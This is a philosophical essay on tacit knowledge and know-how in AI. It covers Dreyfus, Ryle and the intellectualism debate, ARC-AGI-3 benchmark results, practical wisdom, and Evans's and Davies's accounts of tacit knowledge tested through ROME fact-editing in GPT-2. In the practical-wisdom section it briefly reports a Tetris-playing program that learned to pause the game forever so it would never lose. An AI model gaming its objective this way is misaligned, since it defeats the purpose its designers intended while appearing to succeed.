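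Martin and Williams argue that Dreyfus's list of alternatives left out this method. Heuristics are drawn from what experts can say about their play, whereas Deep Blue's store was drawn from how they had actually played. The programmers could therefore use the grandmasters' know-how without needing them to put it into words.

They may overstate how much the stored games contributed to the victory. An exact position seldom recurs after the opening, so from then on Deep Blue had to search deeply along promising lines and score the results, roughly as Shannon had proposed. Its victory therefore also counts against Dreyfus's simpler prediction that a program of this kind would not reach the top level of play. Deep Blue conformed to his third premise, since it applied explicit rules to explicit records, but it still beat the best human player.

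### What Dreyfus said about networks

Neural networks more directly challenge the claim that computers work only on stated facts and rules. A computer running a network follows stated instructions, but these are for multiplying, adding and adjusting weights, and none of them is about faces or chess. Even the older programs did not quite fit Dreyfus's premise. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books pointed out that a heuristic program is completely determinate yet contains no instructions that lead inevitably to a solution.

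"Rules" can mean rules for the machine's operations or rules for the task. When Dreyfus said that nobody can fully state the background as rules, he meant rules for the task. The claim that every digital computer follows rules is true only of rules for its operations. The argument is valid only if "rules" means the same thing in both premises. It did for the programs of the 1960s, whose authors wrote rules for the task, but it does not for a trained network.

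In the late 1980s, Dreyfus and his brother wrote that neural networks might show that people behave intelligently without having a theory of the world. By 1992, they were saying that the programmer's job was now to write an algorithm that lets a computer acquire a skill, without needing a theory of that skill.

The brothers also considered whether a network might develop its own theory of a domain. One can describe any unit as a feature detector by listing the input patterns that activate it and inventing a name for them. But if the network learns one more association, the lists for some units will change, so those features were never a fixed structure of the domain.

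Their own doubt was about generalisation. A network has to treat new examples as it treated old ones of the same type, but it is unclear what counts as the same type. Puzzles that ask for the next number in a series have more than one defensible answer, and most people agree on one because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. Wittgenstein's pupil lacked this sense. A designer can restrict which generalisations a network can find, but the intelligence is then the designer's and will not carry over to other contexts. The brothers suspected that a network could generalise as people do only if it had human needs, emotions and a humanlike body.

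In 2007 Dreyfus considered several attempts to build machines on Heidegger's ideas. The engineer Rodney Brooks's robots consulted their sensors instead of an internal description of the world, but they responded only to a fixed set of features, so what counted as relevant to them never changed. Dreyfus preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how a rabbit learns smells. When a hungry rabbit sniffs out a carrot, connections strengthen in the part of its brain that handles smell. The next time it meets a similar smell, that whole region settles into a pattern shaped by past experience, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Each new smell the rabbit learns slightly shifts all the other patterns. According to Freeman, the pattern reflects what the smell means to the rabbit, such as food, and the rabbit's brain has no list of facts to search. Dreyfus thought a machine that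 worked this way might escape the frame problem. But he thought that to cope in our world it would also need a detailed model of a body like ours, with our desires, pleasures and culture, and he saw no chance of anyone building one.

Present systems show that the brothers were too pessimistic about generalisation. A language model picks up much of our sense of what is reasonable from text that people wrote, somewhat as Deep Blue drew on grandmasters' games, and nobody has to tell it which generalisations to make about steaks or astronauts. If a user describes the crowd or the surface of the moon, a current model will normally interpret "stay near me" sensibly. Evidently a network can do this without a body, at least when people describe the situation to it in words.

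A language model also avoids the regress of frames. Its weights determine how much each part of its input affects the next word, so it does not need to find the right frame before it can decide what is relevant. It can still judge relevance badly, for instance by acting on a note that its own later actions have made false, but this is an ordinary error that people make too.

Dreyfus's point about learning from experience holds up better. Freeman's rabbit changes with every significant sniff, and Dreyfus thought that skilled people likewise keep refining their sense of what matters. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. It adds what it learns during a task to its record as text, which makes that knowledge explicit. Dreyfus's claim about the body may also survive as a claim about whether anything matters *to* the system.

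Sharkey criticises Dreyfus for being too receptive to neural networks. Sharkey argues that Dreyfus said so little about consciousness and acts of understanding that he had no good answer to an approach that reduces intelligence to electrical events. Better performance would not answer this objection, because it is about whether the machine knows anything.

### Knowing what to look for

Before neural networks were good at search, Polanyi and Simon disagreed about whether searching for a solution takes tacit knowledge, in an exchange described by Chuma and colleagues. Polanyi started from a paradox in Plato's *Meno*. Someone who already knows the answer to a question has nothing to look for, but someone who does not know it would not recognise it on finding it, so inquiry seems impossible. Polanyi answered that the searcher does know, but tacitly. He thought that to see a problem is to have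 an "intimation" of how things not yet understood will fit together, and that this intimation guides scientists in choosing a problem and in solving it.

Simon replied in 1976 that we can know exactly what would count as a solution without having one, so a generator of candidates and a test for them are enough to search for one. He cited Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. To look for a counterexample, a computer can generate these even numbers in turn and test each by trying every pair of primes below it. For 10, it finds 3 + 7 and moves on. Nobody knows whether the search would ever end, but the test defines exactly what would count as a counterexample.

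This resolves the paradox, but it does not explain how people search well when there are too many candidates to try. Simon left that to heuristics that people can state.

AlphaGo and AlphaProof have the exact tests that Simon wanted, but learned weights guide their search instead of stated heuristics. The test is the rules of Go for AlphaGo and Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, for AlphaProof, which trained on about 80 million mathematical statements in Lean. Systems of this type have since proved open conjectures. Simon was right that the source of the guidance is no mystery, since it comes from practice games and checked proofs, but nobody has been able to say what the guidance consists of.

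In these systems, a test for solutions therefore does part of the job that Polanyi gave to the intimation. But Polanyi also wanted to explain how scientists recognise a good problem, and the test does not explain that. When people give AlphaProof a conjecture in Lean, they have already judged it worth proving.

### Unstated or unstatable?

Nobody has stated what guides these systems, but that does not show that nobody could. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the stronger claim that human-readable rules cannot completely describe what a language model does, and offers a proof by contradiction. If a complete set of such rules existed, it would be equivalent to an expert system, a program built from if-then rules that specialists supply. But expert systems have historically been weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that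 no such set exists, and that the valuable capabilities are the ones that rules cannot capture.

The proof does not work. The expert systems people actually wrote, mostly by interviewing specialists, were weaker than language models. But a rule set that matched a language model would be a kind of expert system nobody has ever built, so the failures of the 1980s are no evidence about whether it could exist. In one sense it already does, because the model's weights and the instructions for using them are a finite list of explicit steps that reproduces the model's behaviour. Nobody could learn anything about language by reading that list, so the claim has to rest on the words "human-readable". But how much people can read and follow depends largely on length, and Cheng denies that length is the obstacle.

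Cheng's own explanation is that rules cannot capture skills because skills consist of continuously coupled variables, while language and rules are discrete. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*, whose best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has already used. Cheng first says that a thick enough manual could describe all this in theory, but not in practice. Two pages later, Cheng says the same coupling makes such a description impossible in principle.

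The earlier statement is better. Physicists routinely describe continuously coupled variables, and the differential equations for planets that pull on one another take a few lines. The cyclist's rule relating speed, tilt and curve is a simpler example. A language model is also not continuous, since a digital computer stores each weight to a limited number of digits. Cheng also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model could not explain itself. But the theorem concerns what certain formal systems can prove, and it does not stop a system from describing itself. For example, programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own complete text.

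A weaker version of the argument is still defensible. Cheng cites a 2025 theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong for some inputs. If so, no short account of a language model will be complete, though one could still be right about most cases. Chess teachers' advice, for example, is far simpler than a grandmaster's play and sometimes leads to the wrong move, but pupils improve by following it.

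## Knowing how, ability and skill

Gilbert Ryle argued against intellectualism, the view that knowing how reduces to knowing that, by claiming that no stock of truths would turn a stupid chess player into a clever one. Intellectualism implies that a machine that knows how to play chess must know truths about chess. On Ryle's view, the machine needs only the right kind of disposition.

### Ryle's regress

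Ryle's best-known argument, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), is that intellectualism would make it impossible to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it from three premises:

1. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some truth.
3. To use their knowledge of a truth, a person must first contemplate that truth.

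A cook who cracks an egg uses knowledge of how to crack eggs. For an intellectualist, this is knowledge of some truth. Suppose also that the cook must contemplate that truth before using it. Contemplating is also something the cook does, so it uses knowledge of how to contemplate. That is knowledge of a second truth, which the cook must contemplate first, and so on without end, so the cook could never crack the egg. Cooks do crack eggs, so at least one of these premises is false. Ryle rejected the intellectualist premise that knowing how to do something is knowing a truth.

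Intellectualists dispute the other two premises. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that people leaving a room turn the knob and push automatically, using their knowledge that this opens the door without stopping to contemplate it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who revived intellectualism in a 2001 paper, added that the premise about doing things holds only for intentional actions. Someone who trips by accident, unlike a clown who tumbles on purpose, isn't using knowledge of how to tumble. If a truth can come to mind unintentionally, contemplating it takes no know-how, and the regress stops.

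Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replied that Ginet's example shows only that we are not *conscious* of contemplating anything when we open the door. Stanley and Williamson had suggested that contemplating might be no more intentional than digesting food. Noë objected that contemplating, even unconsciously, is something a person does, unlike digestion. This keeps the regress going only if every use of knowledge involves unconscious contemplation, and nobody has given much reason to believe that.

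A later version of the regress argument does not rely on contemplation. A chess player who knows fifty maxims can apply them intelligently or stupidly, and applying them intelligently takes know-how. If that know-how is knowledge of a further maxim, the player must apply that one intelligently too, and so on. Stanley replies that Ryle faces the same problem. If people need know-how to use the truths they know, it is unclear why they do not also need know-how to use their know-how. Both sides therefore end up accepting, as Wittgenstein did about rules, that at some point people simply act.

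### A way to ride a bicycle

Stanley and Williamson also said what kind of truth a person with know-how knows. On their analysis, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if, for some way *w* of riding:

- Hannah knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and
- she thinks of *w* under a "practical mode of presentation".

They needed the second condition because Hannah could watch John ride past, correctly think "that is a way for me to ride too", and still fall off when she tried. A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. If John sees in a mirror a man whose trousers are on fire, and does not realise that he is looking at himself, he believes that *that man's* trousers are burning but not that *his own* are. These are two ways of thinking about the same fact. Similarly, Hannah would know the same truth before and after she learned to ride, but she would think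 of it practically only afterwards.

Many critics find the idea of thinking about a task "practically" obscure. John Koethe suspected that thinking practically about a way of riding a bicycle just means knowing how to ride one, in which case the analysis is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by the intellectualist Carlotta Pavese, who draws a comparison with computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular machine can carry out. On Pavese's account, a person thinks of a task practically if they represent it through instructions they are able to follow, down to the simplest. This explains complex abilities in terms of simple ones, so it avoids circularity as long as the simplest abilities do not count as know-how.

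Noë's more serious objection is that grasping a truth already requires know-how. To grasp that a light is red, someone needs the concept *red*, and having that concept probably consists in being disposed to apply it to red things rather than in knowing truths about redness. If every concept depended on knowing further truths, nobody could acquire a first one. Noë therefore suspects that intellectualists have the dependence backwards, and that all knowledge of truths depends on know-how. An intellectualist can reply that sorting red things from green is only an ability and not yet know-how, but this reply works only if someone can be able to do something without knowing how to do it.

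### The instructor who cannot jump

The usual evidence that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it is the case of a ski instructor. In the fullest version, Pat has taught complex stunts for twenty years and trained Olympic skiers, but has never been able to do the stunts himself. When John Bengson, Marc Moffett and Jennifer Wright described Pat to 190 people, 81% judged that he knows how to do the stunts but cannot do them.

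*Knowing How and Being Able* (Barker, 2024) argues that the case does not even help intellectualists. "Pat knows how to do the stunt" can mean that he knows how *one* could do it or that he knows how *he* could do it, and Stanley and Williamson's analysis concerns the second meaning. If Pat has severe arthritis, there may be no way for him to do the stunt, and so none for him to know. If he has only broken his skis, there is a way and he may know it, but then he also has the ability and lacks only the equipment. Noë similarly distinguishes knowing how to jump from knowing how jumping is done. The survey shows that people will say someone like Pat "knows how", but not which meaning they intend.

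Barker concludes that both sides should accept that know-how requires ability, and should argue instead about whether ability is enough. In *Skill in Epistemology II*, Pavese gives a case in which it is not. Someone might be able to make arm movements that spell out Gray's "Elegy" in semaphore without knowing that the movements spell anything. That person does not know how to signal the poem. On Pavese's view, know-how requires the ability to do the thing *intentionally*.

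A language model is in Pat's position whenever it explains a physical skill. It can give sound advice on tying a bow tie, but it has no hands, so at most it knows how one ties a bow tie. The model can both explain and perform tasks such as writing code or editing a document, so for those we can ask whether it knows how to do them in the full sense.

For an intellectualist, to know how to do a task, the model would have to know that some way of doing it is a way for *it* to do the task, and think of that way practically. Running a chess program is not the same as knowing that the program is a way to play chess, even if Pavese's comparison seems to make the practical part easy, since every computer carries out instructions that it is able to carry out. The instructions in a neural network are also of the wrong kind, because they divide the arithmetic into steps, not the game. A language model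 agent comes closer when it writes itself a plan, such as to run the tests, find the one that fails and correct the file, because the plan is about the task and the agent can perform each step. But most of the skill lies in finding the fault and correcting it well, and the agent may have no plan for that.

*Skill* (Stanley and Williamson, 2017) offers a version of intellectualism that suits this better. It defines skill as a disposition to form the knowledge that guides an action when that knowledge is needed. Someone skilled at conversation knows at one moment that they should speak now, and at another that they should stop. No general formula could tell them this in advance. Dreyfus objects that skilled people cope with situations they have never met, and Stanley and Williamson reply that skilled people form the knowledge they need in the situation itself. On this account, a model's fixed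 weights could be the lasting skill, and what it works out during a task could be the knowledge. Whether what it works out counts as knowledge depends partly on the model's internal mechanisms.

### Capacities and habits

Ryle held that a disposition can be reliable without being know-how. A clock keeps good time and a circus seal performs its tricks perfectly, but we do not credit either with intelligence. Ryle distinguished *habits* from *intelligent capacities*. People acquire habits by drill, and each performance is a copy of the one before, as when a soldier shoulders a rifle or a schoolchild recites the multiplication table. They acquire intelligent capacities by training, and earlier performances change later ones. Ryle's example is a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind, who tests footholds, is ready for a slip, and learns about the rock on the way. The mountaineer need not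 describe any of this, even silently, but must be ready to notice mistakes, correct them, and do better next time.

Gillies (2024), in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, concludes that deep neural networks produce knowledge how. He lists eight things that networks do well, including recognising images and speech, translating and playing Go, and points out that all of them count as knowledge how when people do them. Skilled people often cannot say how they do these things either. Gillies thinks networks mostly lack "knowledge with a rationale", which its holder can justify by explaining it. For example, ancient peoples had always seen day turn to night within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to expect the same in the Arctic. Astronomers can explain both the rule and where it fails. Gillies therefore objects to using networks to choose between job applicants, since a rejected applicant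 may be entitled to reasons.

The argument for knowledge how moves too quickly from what a system does to how it does it. A well-drilled seal also does things that would take know-how in a person, but this doesn't show that the seal has know-how. Gillies himself mentions that imperceptibly changing a few pixels in a photograph can make a network classify an elephant as a car. He treats this as a practical problem and took it as a reason to think self-driving cars were unlikely to become a reality, although driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco. For Ryle, such errors would also be evidence about the kind of disposition the network has, as would the defeats that superhuman Go programs have suffered against unusual play.

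In the 2026 conference abstract *Knowing How in the Age of Machines*, Lavagnoli Gonzalez asks Ryle's question of whether these systems have practical knowledge or only rote skills. The abstract leaves this open but suggests that the opacity of networks fits Ryle's idea that one can know how to do something without being able to explain the rules. It does fit, but opacity cannot settle the question, because the schoolchild reciting tables may be unable to explain the rules either. To tell a capacity from a habit, we have to change the circumstances and see how the system responds.

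### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a test built to do this. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small turn-based games that resemble no existing video game. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. An easy opening level lets the player discover the basic mechanics, and later levels combine them in new ways. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols. The Foundation uses 110 private games for scoring, which it designed to differ from the 25 it has published.

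The score depends on how few moves a player needs. For each level that a system completes,

score = (the smaller of 1.15 and *h*/*a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the system took and *h* is the number taken by a typical person who completed the level. If a person needed 10 actions and the system needed 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. Trying everything until something works therefore earns almost nothing. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. This is the basis for its statement that humans can solve all of them, though not everyone solved every one.

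At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% with very little help, and the others that the Foundation lists scored 0.40% or less under the same conditions. The Foundation had also tried *harnesses*, programs that surround a model and control what it sees, what it keeps and which tools it can use. Researchers had built one by hand after studying some of the published games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In Ryle's terms this looks like a habit, because the researchers had adapted to the games and their harness worked only where a game happened to suit it.

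Scores then rose quickly. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. On the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses its records when they grow too large. An earlier OpenAI model had scored only 7.8% on the official setup of the time, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

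By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 100% score came from the adapted setup.

The adapted setup is the better test of Ryle's question, though the standard one is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms. People who play these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and we wouldn't normally judge their adaptability by erasing their memory after each move and leaving them with notes. The adapted setup also contains no advice about the games, unlike the researchers' harness. With the adapted setup and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of game levels, and about half as many on average.

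Astra also corrected itself in a separate trial, where it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols and could write and run code. It first wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and then for the patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. Astra acted much more like the mountaineer than the soldier. By Ryle's standard, it is hard to deny that it exercises an intelligent capacity within a game.

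The case for know-how is weaker between games. Astra's weights do not change as it plays, so it carries nothing it learned from one game to the next unless something saves its notes and gives them back. A mountaineer who learned a great deal on every climb and forgot it all on the way down would probably still have know-how, though it would be a strange case. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

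### Skill and responsibility

Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, separates skills from mere abilities. Sight is an ability that most people did nothing to acquire, whereas spotting a tumour in an X-ray is a skill, because radiologists learn it by deliberate practice and have some control over how they use it. On Stuart's account, someone has *pragmatic understanding* of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it successfully for their own ends and deserve credit for gaining those skills.

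Stuart denies that current algorithms have any such understanding. To deserve credit, an agent must be aware of what its actions lead to and must have control over them. Stuart's example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins but does not know what a protein is. He also argues that algorithms are sets of rules, which are not agents and cannot act intentionally.

The AlphaFold example is persuasive, but it does not carry over easily to agents built on language models, which can explain what a protein is and revise a plan when an experiment fails. Saying that algorithms are rules does not help, because the question is about the running system, not the written algorithm. Stuart says he is adopting the majority view among philosophers that AI cannot bear responsibility, and he does not claim to have settled the matter. The works he cites for that view date from 2007 to 2020,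 before agents built on language models existed. His definition also makes pragmatic understanding depend on deserving praise. A system that deserved none would lack such understanding even if it matched a radiologist on every scan, including unusual ones. That may be a good reason to withhold the word "understanding", but it is a weaker reason to say that the system does not know how to read scans.

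### Practical wisdom and human values

Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, distinguish *efficient task-completion*, which is doing a well-defined task well, from *intelligent engagement*, which includes judging when, how and why to do it at all. They think most discussions of machine intelligence leave out the second, more ordinary kind. They imagine a man who goes on making excellent omelettes while his house burns down. He cooks skilfully but is being extremely foolish. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, would likewise go on playing superbly while the building burned. Another program, which was supposed to master Tetris, learned to pause the game so that it would never lose.

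People constantly judge whether what they are doing is still worth doing, usually without deliberating. Hasselberger and Lott regard this as the everyday form of what Aristotle called *practical wisdom*, good judgement about how to act and live. Practical wisdom also covers tasks for which nobody can define success beforehand, such as hosting a good party, where the hosts have to work out along the way what would make this one good. ARC-AGI-3 does not test any of this. The models have to discover what winning consists of, but their instructions tell them that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win.

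Hasselberger and Lott argue that *value alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, cannot be left until after engineers have built a system with human-level intelligence. Some people imagine these as separate steps, but Hasselberger and Lott think a system with no sense of which things matter more than others would not yet be intelligent in the human way. They also distinguish acting in accordance with a value from having it. A car that beeps when a passenger's seat belt is unfastened acts in accordance with the value of safety without valuing anything. People value omelettes as one good thing among many in a life, so they leave the kitchen when it catches fire.

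Language models only partly fit the two-step picture in this argument. Developers train them first to predict text and later to behave well, but the text is full of people's judgements about what is worth doing, so the first step already gives a model some grasp of human priorities. If someone asking for help with an omelette mentions that the kitchen is on fire, a current model will normally tell them to get out. AlphaZero could not take in such a fact. Hasselberger and Lott could fairly answer that a model can recognise what people value without valuing it itself.

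For alignment, though, their distinction between completing a task and engaging in it may be more useful. A model that can rank human values correctly when asked may still, in the middle of a long task, carry on with something that is no longer worth doing. To find this out, developers would have to give the model tasks that stop making sense partway through and see whether it stops, since asking about its values would not reveal the problem.

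## Tacit knowledge as hidden causal structure

English speakers turn "The man who is tall is happy" into the question "Is the man who is tall happy?" Moving the first "is" to the front would produce "Is the man who tall is happy?", which they do not say. The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, but few speakers could state it. To explain this, Noam Chomsky proposed in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Children ask such questions correctly long before they have any concept of a main clause.

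W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that behaviour can *fit* a rule without the rule *guiding* it. A falling stone only fits the law of gravity, but a student who recites a rule of Latin grammar while composing a sentence is guided by that rule. Chomsky needed a relation between fitting and guiding, since speakers follow their grammar without being able to recite it. But different sets of rules can produce the same sentences. One grammar might build a three-part sentence by joining A to B and then adding C, and another by joining B to C and then adding A. If a speaker can state neither grammar and both give the same results, it is hard to see what would make one of them the grammar the speaker follows.

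The same problem arises for machines. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour fits both the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat. We could find out which rule fits better by testing the network on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils. But if two sets of rules agree about every possible picture, no such test could distinguish them, so any difference between them would have to lie inside the network.

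### A language of a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans, an Oxford philosopher, answered Quine in 1981 with a language small enough to write out in full. It has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If the name *a* refers to John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of one whole sentence. Another has only twenty-one: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one for putting them together. Three of its axioms are enough for *Fa*:

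- *a* refers to John.
- *F* is true of a thing if and only if that thing is bald.
- A sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of whatever its name refers to.

The two theories give the same meaning to every sentence, so a speaker's ordinary speech and understanding don't favour either theory. Evans proposed treating tacit knowledge of an axiom as a disposition with a real underlying internal state. A speaker who tacitly knows the list has a hundred separate states, while one who tacitly knows the axioms for words has one state for each word. The second speaker's state for *a* helps to produce their understanding of all ten sentences about John.

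This difference would show up in learning. Suppose a teacher explains the ten sentences about John and the ten that call someone bald, which makes nineteen sentences because "John is bald" belongs to both groups. The learner has now met every word in the language. A learner with a state for each word can understand the other eighty-one sentences without further teaching, while a learner who stores whole sentences cannot understand any of them.

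The difference would also show up in how a speaker loses understanding. An injury might destroy a speaker's understanding of "John is bald". If the speaker had a list, they should still understand the other ninety-nine sentences. If they had a state for each word, the injury must have damaged the state for *a* ("John") or the state for *F* ("bald"), so they should lose at least nine more sentences. Revision works the same way. If a speaker with a state for each word learns that *a* refers to James, their understanding of all ten sentences containing *a* should change at once.

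These patterns are evidence for the internal structure but do not define it, because an injury could by chance wipe out ten separate entries in a list, especially if the brain stored all the sentences about John next to each other. Still, Evans showed that which of two theories is correct can be a factual question even when they agree about every sentence, and he described what evidence would bear on it.

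### Davies's three conditions

Martin Davies, another philosopher of language, turned this idea into a test for neural networks in 1990. Budding sets out his three conditions for saying that a system tacitly knows a rule:

1. **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs represent something.
2. **Causal systematicity.** When several steps from input to output share a pattern of meaning, one internal mechanism produces all of them. Davies called this mechanism a *causal common factor*.
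3. **Syntactic structure.** The inputs that belong to the pattern share some property, and this property is what brings the mechanism into play. "Syntactic" here refers to the physical form of an input and has nothing to do with grammar.

In Evans's language, a speaker with a state for each word meets all three conditions. The sentences have meanings, a single state handles every sentence about John, and all those sentences contain the letter *a*. The speaker with a list meets the first but not the second.

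Tacit knowledge in this sense requires more than behaviour that fits a rule, but it doesn't require a stored statement of the rule. A question-answering program that looks up the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has explicit knowledge. A system with tacit knowledge has no such sentence to look up, but something inside it plays the same causal role. Like any disposition, this knowledge stays tacit even if an engineer writes the rule down.

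Davies thought that the networks of his day failed the third condition. These networks represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with the surrounding words. The pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" differs from the one in "drinking coffee". If the inputs about coffee share no property, a common mechanism has nothing to respond to. Davies concluded that such a network might fit a rule perfectly without having even tacit knowledge of the rule.

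This verdict oddly puts a network that copes with new sentences in the same class as a table of stored answers, which cannot cope with new cases. One way to accept the verdict is to adopt the view that *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) attributes to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky and calls "Newtonian". On this view, a linguist's grammar describes an idealised part of what a network does, much as Newton's laws describe the planets' motion well although later physics explains it differently. The explanation of what the network does not depend on its knowing the grammar, tacitly or otherwise. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" model, in which one system, or one aspect of a system, embodies the grammar. We cannot decide between the two by reflecting on networks in general, because different trained networks might fit different descriptions.

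### Budding's case for language models

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense if we relax his third condition. She relies on the *embedding layer*, which turns each word of the input into a long list of numbers. Training gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts, so words with related meanings are like nearby points in a space with many dimensions. Budding replaces Davies's shared property with closeness in this space. Inputs with similar meanings need only fall in the same region, as long as this causes the network to process them in the same way.

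Her example is a small network that answers either "Paris" or "Berlin". Some prompts, such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to", concern the Eiffel Tower, and others concern the Brandenburg Gate. If the network is causally systematic, a single mechanism leads from all the Eiffel Tower prompts to "Paris", and another leads from all the Brandenburg Gate prompts to "Berlin". A network that had memorised the answer to each prompt would give the same answers through a separate mechanism for each prompt.

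We can find out which network we have by changing part of it. If the network uses a shared mechanism for the Eiffel Tower, changing that mechanism to produce "Berlin" should change the answer to every prompt about the tower and no others. In the network that memorised, changing one route should change only one answer. This is Evans's test from loss and revision, but engineers can make precise changes inside a network instead of waiting for an injury.

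Meeting the relaxed condition is weaker evidence than it may seem, because closeness makes a common mechanism possible but does not establish that there is one. "Hot" and "cold", for example, occur in similar contexts and tend to lie close together, but a useful network must treat them differently. For repeated words, though, Budding may be conceding too much to Davies. In the language model GPT-2, the input to the first layer is the sum of a fixed list of numbers for the word and another list for its position in the text. "Coffee" contributes the same numbers to both of Davies's phrases, and its context affects the pattern only in later layers. Davies's objection is more serious where different words pick out the same thing, as with "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower from the 1889 World's Fair".

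### Editing a fact

Budding's main evidence comes from an experiment on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Each layer has two parts. *Attention* brings in information from earlier words, and a small network called an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the numbers for each word separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran the model three times on each factual statement to find out which of these parts recall facts.

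They first gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which it should answer "Seattle", and recorded all its internal activity. They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the numbers for "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. Finally they kept the noise but put back one piece of the recorded activity, to see how far this alone would restore the answer:

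effect of a piece = P(right answer with noise, piece restored) − P(right answer with noise)

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity at a single location recovered up to 8.7 of those points, with the largest recovery at layer 15, on the last word of the subject ("Needle", in the example). The MLPs seemed to be responsible for most of the effect there, since restoring their contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's contribution recovered only 1.6.

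Meng and colleagues took this to mean that the MLPs in the middle layers work as a memory. The numbers for "Space Needle" act as a key *k*, and multiplying them by a table of weights *W* gives a value *v*, which carries what the model has stored about the Space Needle. If so, it should be possible to change one fact by changing *W* so that a chosen key *k*\* gives a new value *v*\*. Their method, called ROME, does this with

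new *W* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

Here Λ is proportional to *v*\* − *Wk*\*, the gap between the desired value and the model's current one. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, based on a sample of Wikipedia. It steers the change away from those keys so that other memories are disturbed as little as possible.

They tested the method on 10,000 records, each consisting of a statement to insert, a paraphrase of it, and an unrelated fact. The edited model completed the inserted statement correctly 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. That result alone is weak evidence about where or how the model stores facts, because simply training one layer on the new statement reached 99.6%. The results on paraphrases and unrelated facts matter more, since editing a causal common factor should affect all the paraphrases and none of the unrelated facts. Budding reports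 that the edits generally, though not perfectly, spread to paraphrases and left unrelated facts unchanged. In her example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin also describes passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

She concludes that the MLPs function as "a kind of causal common factor". She calls the evidence compelling but preliminary, and I would put more weight on "preliminary".

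The paraphrases in tests of this kind usually keep the subject's name, so a mechanism that responds to the words "Eiffel Tower" but not to other descriptions of the tower could pass. Meng and colleagues also found that the associations run in one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A person who learned that the Space Needle had moved would not need to be told both separately, so in this respect the model looks more like Evans's speaker with a list.

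### Where the fact is and where the edit works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits work best where tracing finds the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completes correctly. They traced each fact, edited it at several different layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

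score = (*p* after − *p* before) / (1 − *p* before)

Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME normally edits this model at layer 6. Edits at layer 6 still scored 99% on average. Edits at the other layers tested averaged above 96%, except at the last layer. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, edits scored slightly lower on facts that tracing had placed there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13), though at most layers tracing strength and edit scores were hardly related.

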